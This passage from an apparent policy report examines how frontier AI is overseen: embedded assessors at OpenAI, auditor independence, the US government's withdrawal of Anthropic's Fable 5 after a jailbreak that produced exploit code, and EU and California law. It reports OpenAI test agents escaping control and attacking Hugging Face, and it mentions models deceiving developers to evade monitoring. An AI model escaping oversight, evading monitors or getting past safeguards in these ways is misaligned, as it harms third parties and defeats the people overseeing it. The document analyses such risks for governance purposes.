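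The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce can appeal a decision to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. Transluce will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

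Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the committee otherwise relies on management for information. The committee is less convincing as a judge of disputes, since most of its members are also directors of the commercial company.

The public will receive less, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely for being unfavourable. In statements that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo adds that it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off in May, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could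 report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce has accepted a stricter limit and may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious problem in such a model, the committee would learn of it but would have no duty to disclose it.

Critics say that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. This could discourage people from raising concerns, particularly after the dismissals in October. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist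 for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

By 4 December Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo could explain which restrictions prevented it from reaching a conclusion, and its agreement appears to allow that.

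### How the terms have changed

Earlier evaluators had worked under tighter terms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers how they treated outside testers. One developer said testers had higher usage limits than ordinary customers but were still capped. Under a cap, evaluators can miss rare failures. If a trick gets past Heron's filter once in 2,000 attempts, an evaluator who can make only 500 attempts has about a 78% chance of never seeing it work.

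The institute also asked whether companies kept records of what testers typed. One company said it would not keep them if asked, where technically feasible, and another said it would ask the evaluators for permission. A company that keeps the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the test would then no longer measure anything useful.

In November 2025, OpenAI published parts of its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish research based on their work, which gave the company control over their conclusions as well as its own secrets. The contracts also treated the answers of unreleased models, the evaluators' own work and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, offered to pay all its evaluators, and did not make payment depend on the result.

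| Examination | What the evaluators could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Early versions of models, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with visible reasoning | Written approval |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" models, unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams |
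| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | A veto and a right to redact, neither of which Anthropic used |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | A right to redact, which METR could disclose and Anthropic used heavily |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Selected models, alignment tests and records of earlier runs | Redactions, whose effect Transluce can disclose, and no results on internal-only models |

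Over about a year, the two companies gave up some control over what evaluators may conclude, but kept control over what evaluators may see and which evidence they may publish. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would need a fixed deadline. Otherwise, a company could postpone an embarrassing report by drawing out the repair.

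### When the client chooses the auditor

In all these cases the company decided whom to let in, and it can decide not to invite them back. An auditor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a broader assessment whose details are not yet final. Access to unreleased models may be worth more to a research organisation than money. There is no sign that Transluce will soften its findings, but it could lose future access if it offends OpenAI.

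A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's dependence on the company it audits can distort the audit. Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the regulator.

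The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the first group continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, with a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings at some of the factories. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

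Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that passed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory was not their client, so the false reports probably did not come from a lack of skill.

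The factories in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. This modest reduction came mostly from the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show precisely how much each change contributed.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the simplest part to copy. Each developer could pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund would pay the auditors regardless of their findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to explore such alternatives urgently. The people who run the fund would have to be independent of the AI companies, because if the companies controlled it through an industry body, the auditors would still be working for the companies they audit.

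Random assignment is harder, because it needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, which is a routine skill. OpenAI's programme involves four organisations with different specialities, one of which, METR, has also examined Anthropic. If they were assigned at random, experts on the inner workings of models might have to test a filter against biological weapons. Demand for their work is also about to grow, since the Accord's signatories need auditors by the end of December and European rules call for outside evaluation. For now, an independent body, rather than the company, could choose a suitable auditor for each job.

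Re-checks need fewer people and could begin soon. Suppose Heron's auditors report getting past the filter in 80 of 1,000 attempts. A second team could repeat a random 200 of those attempts and should succeed about 16 times. Getting 12 or 20 successes could easily be chance, but 40 would mean that one of the teams had made a mistake or that the company had changed the filter. The first team would not know in advance which tests the second would repeat, so it would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

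A judgement such as METR's view that the risk of catastrophe was low cannot be checked by going back and measuring the true figure, as the engineers did in Gujarat. A second group of experts could only study the same evidence and see whether they agreed, and they would need the material that Anthropic redacted.

Factories in Gujarat also had a reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. It used its harshest penalties mainly against extreme polluters, which cleaned up the most. An AI auditor's report goes to a board committee and, with redactions, to the public. Better rules for choosing and paying auditors would probably make those reports more honest. The experiment gives much less reason to expect companies to change their behaviour in response, unless somebody could penalise them for a bad report.

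## The US government's review of models before release

The factories in Gujarat had a reason to clean up because the regulator could close them. In June 2026, the US government showed American AI companies that it could do something similar when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered a voluntary programme for reviewing such models, and the programme's rules are still secret.

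### The order of 2 June

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the work, in consultation with the Commerce Department, and were to develop classified tests of models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the NSA, which conducts electronic spying and protects national security networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

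A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and may have it well before the public release. Tech Policy Press reported that an earlier draft, from May, allowed 90 days.

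All of this is optional. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI." It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials for being slow or unfair. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order contains the basic parts of a workable regime and that Trump's mistake was to leave it voluntary.

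The tests are also narrow. Heron, the imaginary model that helps people grow a dangerous virus, would not be a covered model unless it was also very good at hacking. Officials can test for biological risks under separate agreements with companies, but the order does not require them to.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

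At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce cited national security but gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

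Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had the Amazon report and could have repeated the comparison.

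Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing group, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable's users regained access on 1 July.

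Most of what the public knows about the episode comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg made the original order public on 16 June, and Anthropic itself announced the testing group's favourable opinion. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but did not explain what they had found.

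CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the government had also taken part in testing Fable before the launch. The testers may have missed something, or other officials may have applied a stricter standard three days later. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

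### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under the rules on exporting sensitive technology. Its officials can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the rules fit this case poorly. Commerce cited two provisions. One concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

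It is also unclear whether a model's answer to a customer's question counts as an export. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Giving someone the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably qualify. But customers never see the weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

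The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But in a similar case, the rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without a licence, even though an engineer could, with effort, work out the original code from it.

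Others think the government had a better case. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent rules for when to use it. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the legal question.

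### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit a release but did not order it to. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

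OpenAI attributed the restriction to the government's request and cited no legal power or particular danger. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure and says the government vetted the partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the Axios report and statements by OpenAI and Altman. Officials did not publish any findings about the model or explain what had changed in twelve days.

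During those twelve days, one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 July, the day before the reported clearance, OpenAI resumed those tests after the server crash. It isn't publicly known whether officials knew about any of this. They were controlling who could use the model outside OpenAI, but the damage came from the company's own tests.

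### A seven-page secret

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Information's *Trump Administration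 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports from the government's index that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within government.

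The first exemption makes sense for some of the material. If officials published their tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. The case for keeping every line of the framework secret, including any deadlines or the route for a complaint, is weaker. The third exemption mainly protects legal advice and discussions before a decision, so it is an odd fit for a finished policy. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

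### Licensing in practice

In October the national security law site Lawfare published an article describing these arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies in the programme may share models with foreign governments. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the earlier article there explains more fully why he thinks the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional.

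Conner also has support on the political right. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology group, called the June order a de facto "preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Lutnick's statement that the government had worked to "approve" Fable also makes it harder to describe the programme as purely voluntary.

OpenAI waited for clearance before fully launching GPT-5.6, much as a drug company would. Anthropic had already released Fable, so the government's order was closer to a recall. A company that releases a model without telling the government breaks no federal licensing law, but it risks a similar order. These two cases, which occurred within a month, are weak evidence of how officials will treat later models.

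Even if the label is right, this is a long way from an approval regime set up by statute with published rules.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Approval under a statute with published rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls, on a disputed reading | None cited | A law against release without approval |
| Criteria | None published | None published | Known before the company applies |
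| Time limit | None; lifted after 18 days | None announced; cleared after 12 days | A fixed deadline for the decision |
| Reasons | "National security," without details | None published | Written, with sensitive parts removed |
| Appeal | A narrow challenge in court | No formal decision to appeal | An independent court or tribunal |

Companies have few grounds for challenging export control decisions in court because Congress exempted these decisions from the law that companies normally use to contest an agency's actions. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would have struggled to argue its real objection, that the decision was unreasonable.

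If a statute covered Heron and officials allowed no more than 20 successful attacks in 1,000, the company would know the limit months before 1 June. If officials got past the filter 80 times, they would have to refuse approval and give the company that figure. The company could then repair the filter or dispute the test. Under current practice, the company might release Heron, learn a few days later that someone in government was worried, and have to guess what would satisfy them.

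### The bills in Congress

Anthropic has asked for a statute. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the Commerce letter, Dario Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. While complying with the letter, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

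In September, Senate negotiators worked on a draft bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House Accord. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

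At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat pressing for the bill, promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator's objection can stop a bill that supporters are trying to pass without a full vote, so the defeat is weak evidence of how many senators want mandatory reviews. Some Republicans also want to act. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had spent September pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

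The House has more bills but has made little more progress. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines disclosure rules with independent audits and security testing. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Mandatory audits would fill a large gap in the Accord, which leaves each company to set its own standards. However, a bad audit report would not by itself keep a model off the market.

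Anthropic has also written its own bill. On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

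A court test of this kind would have protected Fable, because Commerce could hardly have persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent when older models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the test would probably also allow Heron's release, because uncertainty would favour release under Anthropic's draft, unlike in an approval regime. Officials could prove that attackers got past the filter in 80 of 1,000 attempts, but they would also have to show that one of those attackers was likely to make a weapon soon. They would have to do so before 1 June, while the company held much of the evidence.

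### Political control and the power to compel

Many critics of the June order accept that the government needs some power to stop a release, but object to who used it and how. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been in conflict since February, and the administration was fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk." One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not especially frightened by Fable and were using the law against a company they disliked. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a wider pattern of governing by broad discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

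The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that the government was not only retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Defense Department in February to provide AI on classified systems, yet officials still held back its model for twelve days. OpenAI did get gentler treatment, with a request before launch and a preview for selected partners, while Anthropic had to shut down a service already in use. The difference could reflect favouritism or simply timing. Conner himself allows that the action against Anthropic may have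 been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Political control can also make a review too lenient. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and its officials may hesitate to delay a model when a Chinese competitor is close behind. Stratfor warned in June that limits on American models threatened to hand Chinese rivals a victory. A statute would not remove this pressure, because presidents choose the heads of most agencies. But if it required officials to apply a published standard and give reasons for their decisions, they would find it harder to approve a model that failed the standard.

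The June order had faults, but it got Anthropic to remove both models the same day, even though Anthropic believed the government was wrong. No company board or outside auditor could have done that. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt OpenAI's own releases but has no power over Anthropic, and an auditor's report is no use against a company that refuses to hire an auditor. Only a government can stop a developer that has no safety board, or one whose board has approved a dangerous model.

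Officials sometimes need to act before they can explain everything, especially if criminals are already using a jailbreak. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under such a law, Commerce could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to defend its evidence to a judge. Anthropic could have shown the judge that Haiku 4.5, one of its older models, wrote the same exploit.

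## Legal duties without prior approval: the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. These laws require developers to assess the dangers of their most capable models, disclose what they find and report serious incidents, with penalties for companies that don't. Developers do not need government approval under these laws before releasing a model.

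### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024. Its heaviest duties for model developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that these duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

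The Act says little about how to do all this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

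A company that signs must write a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. By the day of release, it normally has to send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

### Outside evaluators and internal oversight

The Code is more specific than the White House Accord about outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model for systemic risk, with access that can include its internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

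A company can go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is that it has already shown the model to be about as safe as another that has been through a full assessment, which might cover a small update. The second is that it cannot find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Companies could use this second exception often, since qualified auditors are scarce. A company that relies on it must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

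Suppose outside evaluators got past the imaginary Heron's filter in 80 of 1,000 attempts. The company would have chosen those evaluators, just as the factories in Gujarat chose theirs. But their findings would normally go to the AI Office with the company's report, whereas under the Accord they might go only to a committee of directors.

The Code also calls for something like a safety board. The directors, or another suitably independent body such as a council, must oversee how the company manages systemic risk. Other people must manage the risks day to day and check that the safeguards work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document based mainly on the Code, has separate sections on assigning these responsibilities, providing enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could fill the oversight role, but a weaker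 body could too, because the Code does not require a board that can veto a release. European law treats a board as one part of a company's compliance, alongside outside evaluators and a regulator.

### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists what the AI Office can now do:

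- demand information and documents
- get access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer that takes in €40 billion a year could owe €1.2 billion. A developer can be fined just for refusing to supply information, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

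The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. This power addresses much of the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

So far, the AI Office prefers to talk with developers. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice of tool in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August." It may use its formal powers if a dialogue is not sufficient. Dialogue makes sense for a new regulator that still has much to learn from developers, but it is hard for outsiders to judge. The Commission's account does not name any company or describe any change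 that a company made as a result.

European and American developers know the procedure for EU fines. The Commission must first set out its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure to rely on when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June. However, Commerce got two models withdrawn in an evening, which would probably take the AI Office much longer.

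### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of these limits but argues that the state must keep its definition of a frontier model up to date. Otherwise, a developer might reach the same capabilities with less computing power and escape the law.

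In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover the company's governance, cybersecurity and safeguards, and catastrophic risks from using models internally. Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a report before it deploys a new model. Companies may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

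Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the Act's narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

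OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face therefore triggered no duty under SB 53, and OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not a model that sabotaged its developer's own systems.

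The Act also bars companies from punishing employees who assess or manage these risks for telling the attorney general or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise such concerns and pass them on to officers and directors at least every quarter. This reporting channel could be one of the Act's most useful provisions for a safety board that otherwise hears only from management. The Act would not settle a case like that of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, because it protects reports of danger or lawbreaking rather than every disagreement over safety.

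SB 53 does not require an audit. A July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they followed their own safety rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) said the late date would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then dropped the requirement. Under the final law, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved in assessing a model, but it can comply by stating that it used none.

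### When a broken promise becomes a violation

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

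Suppose Heron's developer has promised in its framework to test every safeguard in at least five languages, but staff test the filter only in English. The safety board might notice, accept an excuse and let the release go ahead. The attorney general could still sue the company, even if nobody had used Heron to do harm. A director who wants the missing tests done can now cite a legal duty as well as a company policy.

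Five weeks after the Act took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this kind of violation. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The watchdog said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods. It told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

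The dispute shows that this approach gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Anyone with the test records can tell whether a company kept a promise to test in five languages, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove a breach of a promise to do "appropriate testing". Companies can also rewrite a framework, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The Act did not prevent this because it requires companies to keep their current promises but sets no minimum for those promises.

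### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and much broader laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, which have traditionally included things like a factory that poisons a river.

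Bonta's argument nonetheless resembles the idea behind SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, then broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

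Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the challenged practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, that could cost far more than a $1 million penalty. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

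The Unfair Competition Law may still give SB 53 more force, because it allows a court to treat a violation of another law as an unfair business practice. A company's failure to follow its safety framework could therefore become part of a larger case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four private organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, also use the law to ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

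The defendants in Bonta's case include the OpenAI Foundation, which houses the Safety and Security Committee. His office had helped secure the committee's powers a year earlier, but he evidently did not think its oversight made a lawsuit unnecessary. Getting information has been slow even for an attorney general. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

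### The first year of "trust but verify"

The most thorough assessment of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer. The title describes the law's method, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The writers see this method as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. A disclosure law can produce some of the evidence legislators need for stricter rules.

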